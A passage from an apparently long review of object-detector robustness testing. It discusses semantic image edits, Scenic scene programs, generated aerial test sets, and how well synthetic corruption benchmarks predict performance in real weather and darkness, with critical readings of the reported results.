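where $L_{\text{obj}}$ is the penalty for failing to report an object, $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the penalty for naming the wrong class, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If the templates are a brown cow and a black one, the search can mix their coats in any proportion, and it can choose a different mixture for each part. It can't borrow a zebra's stripes, because no template has them.

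The researchers tested YOLOv3 on three sets of 37,000 edited COCO photographs. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and the share of objects for which the detector's confidence fell.

| What the search changed | mAP | Confidence fell, edited objects | Confidence fell, other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2 | | |
| Appearance of one object | 62.4 | 75% | 59% |
| Appearance and position of one object | 59.5 | 78% | 59% |
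| Appearance and position of two objects | 46.5 | 77% | 62% |

According to the paper's abstract, changing the appearance of a single object lowers performance by more than 20 points. But the table shows a loss of 18.8 points from changing appearance alone, and the loss exceeds 20 points only when the search can also move the object.

The starting score of 81.2 is suspiciously high, since YOLOv3 scores 46.1 on COCO's ordinary test images. The edited photographs come from COCO's training set, so YOLOv3 was trained on the originals. Some of the loss may come from replacing a familiar object with an unfamiliar one, whatever its colour. Repainting every object with its original appearance would measure this effect. The paper shows a few such repaintings but gives no mAP for them. YOLOv3 detected them with about the same confidence as the originals, or more.

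The last column is also less striking than it looks, because it counts any fall in confidence, however small. If the edits changed the other objects' scores at random, about half would fall, and 59% is only slightly more than that.

### Does the object still belong to its class?

To check the labels, Shetty and colleagues showed people 250 real and 250 edited objects, each marked with a box, and asked whether the object belonged to the stated class. Three people judged each object, and the majority accepted the label for 99% of the real objects and 93% of the edited ones, but for only 11% of objects with a random label. The template rule therefore kept most edited objects within their class.

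People also rated how typical each object looked on a scale from 1 to 5. Most real objects scored 4 or 5, and edited ones tended to score 2 or 3. Among the real objects, YOLOv3 was right about more than 70% of the most typical ones but only 35% to 40% of those rated between 1 and 3. Unusual appearance therefore seems to reduce the detector's accuracy in unedited photographs too.

The question gave people two hints that the detector didn't have: where the object was and what it might be. These hints matter because the search sometimes succeeded by camouflaging the object. A frisbee in the colours of the background is easy to confirm when a box surrounds it, but someone looking at the whole picture might miss it. The 93% figure supports the class labels, but it doesn't show that people would have found every object unaided.

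The search also exploited more revealing weaknesses. A change of colour switched the detector's label for one animal from "cow" to "horse", and the detector labelled a dog repainted white as a "sheep" because there were sheep nearby. In other pictures, the moved object partly covered a neighbour, which the detector then missed.

### Worst cases and typical cases

The loss of 18.8 points comes from a search for appearances that make the detector fail, so it does not estimate the loss under ordinary variation in appearance. Suppose a detector recognises a cow in 99 out of 100 possible coats. Testing it on coats picked at random will give a failure rate of 1%, while a search that always finds the one coat it misses will give a failure rate of 100%. Only the first rate is useful for predicting how often the detector will fail on a farm.

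Shetty and colleagues also ran a standard adversarial attack that could change each pixel in one object's box by at most 8 out of 255. It lowered mAP to 58.7, about as much as changing one object's appearance and position did. The advantage of the semantic search is that a person can look at the white dog and work out what went wrong.

Such examples can also serve as training data. Shetty and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 on both real and edited images and compared it with a version fine-tuned only on real images. They tested both versions on COCO and UnRel, a set of photographs that show objects in unusual relationships.

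| Fine-tuning | COCO | UnRel |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 46.2 | 38.8 |
| One object edited without the template rule | 45.8 | 37.9 |
| Two objects edited, one round | 46.9 | 39.8 |
| Two objects edited, four rounds | 47.1 | 40.8 |
| AutoAugment | 47.0 | 40.4 |
| AutoAugment and two objects edited | 47.8 | 41.5 |

Each new round attacked the latest version of the detector. Edits made without the template rule made the detector worse, which is good evidence that the rule matters. The gains from the other edits were small, and AutoAugment, which applies general-purpose changes to the whole image, did nearly as well as four rounds of searching. Combining the two methods worked best, so the detector must have learned something from the edited objects that it did not learn from AutoAugment.

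### Edits from text instructions

Image editors that follow text instructions have since made a special painting network unnecessary. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) uses such an editor to search through named features instead of lists of numbers. The user writes a requirement, such as "if there is a traffic cone in the rover's path, label it as a cone", and a tree of features that shouldn't affect the result. "Background", for example, branches into natural and man-made things.

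The software edits the broadest features first. If the model under test fails, a vision-language model compares each image it failed on with the original and describes the differences. The software groups similar descriptions and uses the most common ones as the features for the next round. In one test it identified teal vehicles as a cause of failure, although the user's tree didn't include that colour.

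Mozumder and colleagues tested three models, but only one is an object detector, a YOLOv8 model that finds cones and pedestrians for an experimental NASA rover. Another controls the steering and acceleration of a simulated car, and the third labels each pixel in photographs of Mars. The most detailed results are for the simulated car, which wrongly accelerated in 39.7% of tests when the vehicle ahead was changed to green and in 10.5% when it was changed to a truck. For the rover's detector, they report only that broader changes to the background caused more failures than specific ones.

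Across the three models, an average of 93.4% of the edited pictures still met the condition in the requirement, and 16.3% of the tests failed. This isn't the failure rate to expect in use, because it leaves out several features that caused no failures in the first round, and the software followed up those that did. Invalid pictures could also account for some of the failures. If the model failed on all of the 6.6% of pictures that seemed to break the condition, they would make up about 40% of all failures. But the researchers looked at some of these pictures and concluded that the automatic check had rejected valid ones.

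Another weakness of the rover results is that the detector's failures were found using edited versions of generated pictures rather than pictures from the rover's camera. The researchers started from generated pictures because the recorded ones were too similar to one another.

A similar tool, Gen4Seg, edits the colour, material, size and position of objects to test segmentation models, which label pixels instead of drawing boxes. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of these models on PASCAL photographs in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*. Changing an object's material lowered the models' average score from 83.2 to 60.0, while reconstructing the photographs without an edit lowered it by only 1.2 points.

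### Scenes written as programs

All these methods start from an existing picture. Scenic, a programming language introduced by Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, describes a scene from nothing and passes it to a simulator, which draws it. A short program in the original syntax might read:

```
ego = Car
other = Car offset by (-4, 4) @ (10, 30),
    facing (-15, 15) deg relative to roadDirection
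require (distance to other) < 25
```

The first line puts the car that carries the camera at a random point on a road. The next two lines put another car 10 to 30 metres ahead and up to 4 metres to either side, turned up to 15 degrees from the direction of the road. Each pair of numbers in brackets is a range from which Scenic draws a value at random. The last line discards any scene in which the cars are 25 metres or more apart, about a quarter of the draws. Scenic's built-in rules also discard scenes in which cars overlap or the second car is out of the camera's view.

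The program therefore describes a probability distribution over scenes, and each run samples a new scene from it. The tester decides how common each condition is. For example, a line that begins `require[0.9]` makes a condition hold in at least 90% of scenes. Unlike the result of an adversarial search, a failure rate measured on these scenes is an average, but over the tester's distribution rather than real roads.

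Fremont and colleagues tested squeezeDet, a small car detector, on scenes rendered in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. They trained it on 4,000 game images of one to four cars, then wrote separate programs for good and bad conditions.

| Test scenes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Noon, sunny | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Midnight, rainy | 72.8% | 92.8% |

Rain at midnight mainly produced extra boxes, since recall was only 1.5 points lower than at noon. In real recordings, YOLO11m found far fewer people at night than by day. The two detectors and their training differ too much to compare directly, but concluding from the game images that cars are easy to find in the dark would be risky.

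Fremont and colleagues started from an image in which the detector had drawn three boxes around one car. They wrote programs that kept most of the scene fixed and varied the rest, and generated 150 images from each. Precision on the original image was 33.3%, because only one of the three boxes was correct. It averaged 50.5% when only the background changed and 80.3% when the car's model and colour changed, so the background probably mattered least. Further programs suggested that the detector also had trouble with cars close to the camera and cars seen from certain angles.

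Replacing a tenth of the training images with scenes of close cars raised precision on the general test from 82.9% to 87.4% and lowered recall from 92.7% to 91.6%. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the one image the detector had originally failed on instead lowered precision to 78.7%. The varied scenes seem to have taught the detector about close cars in general rather than about a single image, as the copies did.

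The extended paper, *Scenic* (2020), describes how to combine several scenarios into one. Scenic is still in use, and *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares language models that write Scenic programs for the CARLA driving simulator.

### A testbed of generated aerial photographs

Image generators can now produce whole scenes without a simulator. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (Panev, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test detectors that find vehicles in images taken from directly above. The system draws random combinations of scene type, season, weather and vehicles, and GPT-5 turns each combination into a prompt for Google's Imagen 3.

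Generated pictures don't always match their prompts, so another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, records what each picture shows. The system sorts the pictures by this record instead of by the prompt. If a condition is too rare, the system edits existing pictures to produce more examples of it, for instance by changing autumn to summer. This process produced 5,453 pictures.

Two further models proposed boxes around the vehicles, and a person approved or rejected each one. The person approved 31,519 of 53,885 boxes (58.5%), so automatic labels alone would have been unusable. The person could not draw new boxes, so a vehicle that both models missed has no label, and detecting it counts as a false positive.

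Panev and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and ViTDet, a transformer-based detector, on each of three real aerial datasets (DOTAv2, LINZ and UGRC). They tested the nine detectors on the generated pictures and counted a scene type as weak if the detector's AP on it was more than one point below its overall AP. City scenes were weak for all nine detectors, industrial scenes for seven and desert scenes for two.

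### How far the results agree with real data

The paper states that these patterns closely match the detectors' weaknesses on real data, but it reports AP by scene type only for generated images, so it never measures the match. A direct comparison looks feasible, because the researchers had already used Gemini to sort samples of the three real datasets by scene type. They could have calculated AP for each type and compared the rankings.

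The evidence that the generated cities resemble real ones is indirect. Retraining the detectors with about 2,000 additional real photographs of each relevant weak scene type, taken from Miami, Los Angeles and Phoenix, raised AP on the generated pictures for all nine detectors, by between 0.9 and 13.4 points. For detectors first trained on DOTAv2, adding the same number of random images from LINZ or COCO helped less and often lowered the scores. The real city photographs would probably not have helped if the generated cities looked nothing like real ones.

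Part of the gain may come from the labels. The added photographs were labelled the same way as the generated test pictures, with the same two models and a human check, but LINZ and COCO were not. The detectors could have learned these labelling conventions, such as whether a trailer counts as a vehicle.

All nine detectors were tested on the same images, so their results don't independently confirm a weakness in cities. If Imagen 3 draws cars in crowded streets badly, or the labelling models miss more of them there, every detector will seem weak in cities. A shortage of city photographs in training can't fully explain the weakness, since urban and residential areas are the two most common scene types in DOTAv2.

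Even a successful comparison would be limited evidence, because with nine scene types, two unrelated rankings would agree on the worst type one time in nine by chance. A match over the whole ranking would be stronger evidence, but it still wouldn't show that the losses are the right size. In the saw tests, for example, the loss measured with edited hands was larger than the loss caused by real gloves. A correct ranking is enough to decide which photographs to collect next, but a safety case also requires the size of the loss.

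Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021), in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, turn a Scenic program into a search query. If a detector fails on a simulated scene, an engineer can retrieve real images that match the program and check whether the detector fails on those too.

The search software was tested with five queries on 700 nuScenes images. It found all the images that three people had agreed were matches, along with some they had missed. It also returned eight wrong matches for a pedestrian in a junction, because the dataset's labels put the pedestrians in the wrong place. The experiment didn't test a detector, so it doesn't show how many simulated failures are real. Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025) extended the method to video in *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*, but still described that question as open.

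One of the five queries, for a car cutting in front of the camera, returned no matches. Engineers can use an empty result to decide what to record next, but not to confirm the simulated failure. This limitation matters because people generate scenes mainly to test situations that are rare in real data. Agreement between simulated and real results is easier to establish for common scenes, and nobody has checked whether it also holds for rare ones.

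### What the generator leaves out

Generated tests also have gaps. Panev and colleagues requested every season, scene type and kind of weather equally often, but Imagen 3 produced some more often than others. The editing stage reduced the imbalance in scene types, seasons and the presence of vehicles by 36% to 78%, but almost doubled the imbalance in weather. The researchers suspect that the generator is biased against certain combinations. It also failed to carry out some requests to turn sunshine into cloud, left small cars in place when asked to remove them, and sometimes changed the cars while changing the weather.

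Such gaps are easy to overlook because a missing condition doesn't lower the score. The 5,453 pictures cover 304 combinations of scene, season and weather, an average of about 18 each, so some combinations must have fewer. A detector could be very poor at finding cars in snowy industrial areas, and the results for industrial scenes might not visibly change. Publishing the number of pictures for each combination would at least show where the test provides little evidence.

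Other methods have more specific limits. Shetty and colleagues kept each object's pose, so their search can't reveal that a detector misses people who are lying down. Fremont and colleagues had 13 car models to choose from, and Scenic programs couldn't add models that the game couldn't draw.

Automatic checks may not reveal these gaps. Gemini and Imagen 3 both come from Google, and if they were trained on similar images, they may cover the same narrow range of desert scenes. The Gemini check would then accept a set of deserts that all look alike. Repeating the test with an unrelated generator would help, since a weakness that appears with only one generator is more likely to come from the images than from the detector.

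## How semantic failures compare with corruption failures

Corruption tests need no new photographs or labels, so they would save a lot of work if their results also held for semantic changes such as snow, darkness, cartoons and unfamiliar backgrounds. A few studies have tested the same detectors under both kinds of change.

### Corruption scores and real conditions

Michaelis and colleagues checked their corruption benchmark against photographs from BDD100K. They trained one Faster R-CNN on images labelled as clear weather and tested it on images of rain and snow, then trained another on daytime images and tested it on night images. They also tested their Cityscapes detector on the simulated fog of Foggy Cityscapes. The table gives the AP in each condition and, in brackets, that AP as a share of the clear or daytime score, which is the same ratio as rPC. The fog thickness determines the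 visibility figures.

| Condition | Ordinary training | Stylised images only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 27.6 (99.3%) | 21.0 (100.5%) | 28.0 (101.1%) |
| Snow | 23.6 (84.9%) | 18.7 (89.5%) | 24.2 (87.4%) |
| Night | 21.5 (71.7%) | 16.8 (70.0%) | 22.5 (75.0%) |
| Simulated fog, 600 m visibility | 30.2 (83.0%) | 26.2 (91.9%) | 32.2 (88.7%) |
| Simulated fog, 300 m | 25.1 (69.0%) | 24.7 (86.7%) | 29.9 (82.4%) |
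| Simulated fog, 150 m | 18.7 (51.4%) | 22.5 (78.9%) | 26.2 (72.2%) |

Rain seems harmless here, but the researchers warn that many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads. They also selected images by weather label alone, without controlling for time of day. If the clear set contains a larger share of night scenes than the rainy set, darkness lowers the clear score more, and the comparison understates the harm from rain. They couldn't test real fog because the BDD100K validation set has only 13 foggy images.

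Michaelis and colleagues conclude that scores on their benchmark predict performance under natural distortions. Training on ordinary and stylised images together did give the highest AP on all three corruption benchmarks and in every row of this table, but the gains were much smaller in real conditions. It raised the corrupted score by 12% to 41%, depending on the dataset, but the score in real conditions by only 1% in rain, 3% in snow and 5% at night. These gains, of 0.4 to 1.0 points, are small enough to come from chance differences between training runs. The gain in the thickest fog was 40%, almost the same as the 41% on Cityscapes-C, but that fog was synthetic, added by software to the same Cityscapes photographs.

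rPC was a worse guide than AP. Training on stylised images alone raised rPC by 13 to 18 percentage points on the three corruption benchmarks, yet it slightly lowered the share of AP kept at night.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares many more models, but they are segmentation models rather than detectors. It scores each Cityscapes-trained model on the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3 and on the real fog, rain, snow and night of ACDC, then measures how closely the two sets of scores agree.

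| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

They conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real conditions, but this is too strong for individual conditions. Scores on synthetic corruptions account for 58% of the variation between models in the overall average, but only 12% for fog and 7% for night (these figures are squared correlations). The brightness corruption makes a picture lighter, so it was unlikely to predict performance in the dark. A corruption's name is also a poor guide to its use, since synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did.

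Much of even the 0.76 correlation may come from general model quality, because good models tend to score well on any test. Corruption testing is worth the extra work only if its scores predict ACDC results better than ordinary Cityscapes scores do. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* repeats the analysis, again for segmentation, and no study of similar size seems to exist for detectors. One would be feasible, since Mahin and colleagues have already tested five detectors on ACDC.

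Digitally darkening images can greatly underestimate how much real darkness affects a detector. *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness* (Premakumara, Jalaian and colleagues, 2023) tested two versions of DETR and two of YOLOv4. Darkening COCO images with a brightness factor of 0.2 lowered their mAP by 3 to 5 points. On ExDark, which contains real photographs taken in poor light, the same detectors scored 14 to 32 points lower than on COCO. The scenes in ExDark differ from those in COCO, so darkness may not explain the whole gap, but the result is consistent with the weak correlation for night.

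Standard corruptions can also be harsher than everyday image defects. Becker and colleagues found that they generally lowered detection scores more than distortions from image-quality research, which imitate realistic defects and may leave the structure of objects intact.

### Do the benchmarks rank detectors alike?

Faster R-CNN loses 49.8% of its AP on COCO-C and 55.7% on COCO-O, according to Mao and colleagues. They also measured how far each set lies from ordinary COCO images, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the same measure that Gao and colleagues applied to images with inserted cars. It compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the image features in two sets:

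$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

The FID from COCO is 41 for COCO-C and 132 for COCO-O, but COCO-O does only slightly more harm to detectors. COCO-C reuses COCO's own photographs, with the same objects in the same places, which keeps its FID small however badly the noise affects a detector. Among four collections of unusual photographs and drawings based on PASCAL classes, the performance loss tends to grow with distance, from 27% at an FID of 91 to 60% and 72% at almost 150, but COCO-C doesn't fit this pattern. An engineer therefore can't use the FID to decide whether a corruption or a semantic change is the harder test, just as the size of a pixel change doesn't show how much harm a corruption will do.

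Mao and colleagues also report that COCO-C scores rise steadily with COCO scores, whereas COCO-O scores follow them less closely. They take this as a sign that COCO-O measures something ordinary tests miss. For older detectors, though, COCO-C and COCO-O agree very well. Seven combinations of detector and backbone appear in the results of both Mao and colleagues and Michaelis and colleagues. The COCO and COCO-C scores in the table come from the earlier paper, by Michaelis and colleagues.

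| Detector | Backbone | COCO | COCO-C | COCO-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) | 41.3 | 23.4 | 20.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 (32x4d) | 40.1 | 22.3 | 20.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 19.1 |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 18.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 37.3 | 18.7 | 17.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 16.4 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 16.6 |

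The correlation between the last two columns is 0.98. The table's COCO scores have a correlation of 0.89 with COCO-O, or 0.93 if we use the COCO scores from Mao and colleagues. Cascade R-CNN illustrates the difference, ranking second on COCO but fourth on both robustness benchmarks, because its strength lies in an elaborate head rather than a strong backbone. Among these seven detectors, a corruption test would have predicted performance on cartoons and tattoos very well.

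But all seven are convolutional detectors trained on similar data, so their agreement may not extend to other detectors. In a wider group of 25 detectors, Mask R-CNN with a ViT-B transformer backbone ranked first on COCO and eighth on COCO-O. FIBER-B, which was trained on a large number of image-text pairs, ranked third on COCO and first on COCO-O. A detector's training data probably matters much more for cartoons than for noise.

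#### Detectors that accept text prompts

In *Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors*, Chhipa, De and colleagues (2024) tested three such detectors on corruptions, collected pictures and new backgrounds. The backgrounds came from COCO-DC, which Malik and colleagues made by repainting everything around the objects. The COCO-C columns below are averages over the 15 corruptions, calculated from the published scores.

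| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | COCO-C, mildest | COCO-C, strongest | COCO-DC, original | COCO-DC, coloured | COCO-DC, textured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT | 26.4 | 16.0 | 20.3 | 8.1 | 42.5 | 33.4 | 30.6 |
| YOLO-World | 39.3 | 23.4 | 26.7 | 6.3 | 49.8 | 29.3 | 28.4 |
| Grounding DINO | 48.4 | 41.5 | 22.5 | 14.1 | 40.4 | 44.4 | 43.9 |

The ranking changes even within COCO-C. By the average of the published scores, YOLO-World leads at the mildest of the five severity levels and Grounding DINO leads at the other four. YOLO-World comes last at the strongest level, where its AP on pixelated images is only 0.6. The paper's text, however, describes YOLO-World as the best of the three at every level.

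Some of these figures look wrong. Grounding DINO's COCO score comes from another paper, and the fall from 48.4 to 26.1 under the slightest brightening is far too large to be the effect of brightness. Its highest fog score here is 23.9, whereas the test-time adaptation study mentioned earlier reported 44.2 for the same detector. It also scores higher on coloured backgrounds than on the original ones. YOLO-World loses 6.5 points between the first and second levels of brightening but less than 2 points at each later step, which suggests that something besides the brightness changed. Chhipa and colleagues also prompted each detector with only the classes present in the image, so it could not report a dog in a picture without one. This makes the task easier than the usual test with all 80 classes.

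The comparison between YOLO-World and OWL-ViT doesn't rely on the most doubtful numbers. YOLO-World is well ahead on COCO-O, but it falls behind on coloured and textured backgrounds and under the strongest corruptions. It loses 43% of its AP on textured backgrounds, while OWL-ViT loses 28%. So at least for text-prompted detectors, a high rank on collected pictures doesn't guarantee a high rank when only the background changes.

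### Are the errors of the same kind?

Detectors that lose the same amount of AP can make different mistakes. The five detectors in *ContextShift* all lost about 50% of their mAP on COCO-O, but on new backgrounds the increase in missed objects ranged from 23.5% for YOLO26M to 71.8% for Faster R-CNN.

Part of this contrast comes from comparing mAP with a count of misses. AP on the new backgrounds fell by 21% to 25% for four of the five detectors and by only 8% for YOLO26M. The COCO-O losses are also hard to reconcile with those of Mao and colleagues, who found 56% for Faster R-CNN and 58% for Deformable DETR. The two papers may have used different weights or scoring rules. The finding that YOLO26M did not stand out on COCO-O is still useful, but the evidence for large differences among the other four detectors depends on the choice of measure.

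A fairer comparison would sort the errors of one detector under both kinds of change. The six error types defined by Bolya and colleagues could be used for this, and *Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) adapts them to pairs of tests. The method checks each labelled object twice, for instance in the clean image and in a noisy copy, and records whether the detector found it both times, once or never. For every miss, it looks for a box that was nearly correct but had the wrong class, fit too loosely, or both. If there is none, the object counts as simply missed.

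Theodoridis and colleagues applied this to a Mask R-CNN with a backbone designed for robustness, using Gaussian noise at severity 3. The noise still harmed detection considerably, but the detector also found some objects it had missed in the clean photographs. Overall recall hides such gains. If a detector finds 80 of 100 objects before the noise and 60 after, it may have lost 20, or lost 25 and gained 5.

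The error types describe the output, not the cause. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) reports that most errors counted as poor location in this scheme come from the detector's classification component. This could happen if the detector draws a good box, gives it too low a score, and keeps a looser one instead. The method also starts from the labelled objects, so it ignores boxes drawn where there is no object.

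No study seems to have compared error types under corruption and semantic change for the same detector. Such a comparison would be fairly easy because COCO-C and the plain-background images in *ContextShift* are both made from COCO's validation photographs and keep the objects in place, so the same labels apply to both.

*ContextShift* provides the closest available comparison. Blurry noise in the background reduced the number of objects with a candidate box by 8.4% and confidence in the remaining boxes by 6.3%. Natural backgrounds, averaged over the five levels of compatibility, reduced the number of objects with a candidate box by 9.8% but confidence by only 0.4%. This suggests that noise both removes boxes and lowers confidence in those that remain, while an unfamiliar scene mostly removes boxes. However, the noise covered only the background, and corrupting the whole image could have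 different effects.

Semantic changes and corruptions can cause the same kinds of errors. A badly corrupted image can also cause a detector to output no boxes, and heavy sawdust lowered both the precision and recall of the saw's hand detector.

#### Crowded and simple scenes

Corruption seems to reduce detector performance mostly in images with many objects. Pathak and colleagues found that almost all their detectors performed well on corrupted images that contained only one object. Under strong pixelation, detectors kept about 60% of their performance on ODinW-13, a group of 13 smaller datasets, which is nearly twice the share they kept on COCO. About half the ODinW-13 images contain a single object, compared with 12% in COCO.

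The number of objects can't be the whole reason, because 38% of LVIS images have a single object, yet detectors were no more robust on LVIS than on COCO. Object size matters too, since detectors tended to handle pixelation better for classes with larger objects, with a correlation of about 0.5. Class frequency made almost no difference on ODinW-13.

In *ContextShift*, new backgrounds appeared to have the opposite effect, raising misses by a much larger percentage for lone objects than in the test that included crowded pictures. This may be mostly because the detectors missed few lone objects to begin with, as they kept about the same share of their AP in both tests. The lack of neighbours to provide context could also contribute.

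### Do the same remedies work?

Mao and colleagues tested three training methods on COCO-O that other researchers had developed for different purposes.

| Method | Detector | COCO, before and after | COCO-O, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised copies | Faster R-CNN | 37.4, 36.7 | 16.4, 20.4 |
| Det-AdvProp | EfficientDet-D1 | 40.2, 40.8 | 22.0, 22.9 |
| RobustDet | SSD | 42.0, 31.0 | 18.7, 13.7 |

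Stylised training raised the COCO-O score by 24%, twice the 12% gain that Michaelis and colleagues measured on COCO-C, so it helped more with collected pictures than with the corruptions it was meant to address. This is less surprising given that stylised copies take their colours and textures from paintings, and COCO-O includes paintings, cartoons and sketches. The gains were far smaller on real road photographs, which look nothing like paintings. The published COCO-O result is an average across domains. Separate results would show whether the weather photographs improved as much as the paintings, in which case the detector probably learned something general.

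The other two methods both train on adversarial images. Det-AdvProp is designed to improve ordinary accuracy, and it uses separate normalisation settings for adversarial images so that they don't disturb the features learned from clean ones. It gained slightly on both datasets. RobustDet is designed to resist attacks, and it lost 26% of its COCO score and 27% of its COCO-O score. It became a worse detector in general, but its sensitivity to the change of domain didn't change much, so training it to resist tiny adversarial changes did not make it more resistant to cartoons. These figures may use a more lenient scoring rule, because SSD's starting score of 42.0 is far above the 29.5 that the same paper lists for SSD elsewhere.

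Mao and colleagues also retrained YOLOX-S, a small one-stage detector, leaving out one of its usual image alterations each time. Without MixUp, which blends two training images into one, the detector's COCO-O score fell from 19.8 to 17.7. Random colour changes contributed only 0.3 points, although they seem closer than MixUp to the way cartoons differ from photographs.

For darkness, Premakumara and colleagues report a much larger benefit from simply darkening part of the COCO training set digitally. They retrained their four detectors on the altered set and tested them on the real photographs in ExDark. With 70% of the training images darkened, mAP rose from 51.9 to 76.5 for the larger DETR, from 48.3 to 66.9 for the smaller one, from 49.5 to 62.5 for YOLOv4 and from 32.5 to 56.7 for YOLOv4-tiny.

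If these gains are real, a corruption can be a poor test of darkness and still be good training for it, but there are reasons to doubt them. The scores listed for training without darkened images are identical to those of the ready-made models, so longer training may explain some of the improvement. After retraining, the larger DETR scored almost as well in the dark as on ordinary COCO images, which would be surprising because camera detectors in other tests lost a third or more of their score at night. YOLOv4-tiny also starts with a higher COCO score than the smaller DETR, which is unexpected for a cut-down model built for speed.

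Training on edited backgrounds is the obvious remedy for failures caused by context, but it isn't clear whether it also protects against corruption. *ContextShift* reports results for its retrained detectors only on COCO photographs and its own edits. Training on rotated or shrunken objects helped mainly with the same edit, whereas training on swapped backgrounds helped about as much with rotated and shrunken objects as with new backgrounds. Training on a corruption can also have narrow benefits, since earlier work that Michaelis and colleagues cite found that it didn't help with other types of corruption.
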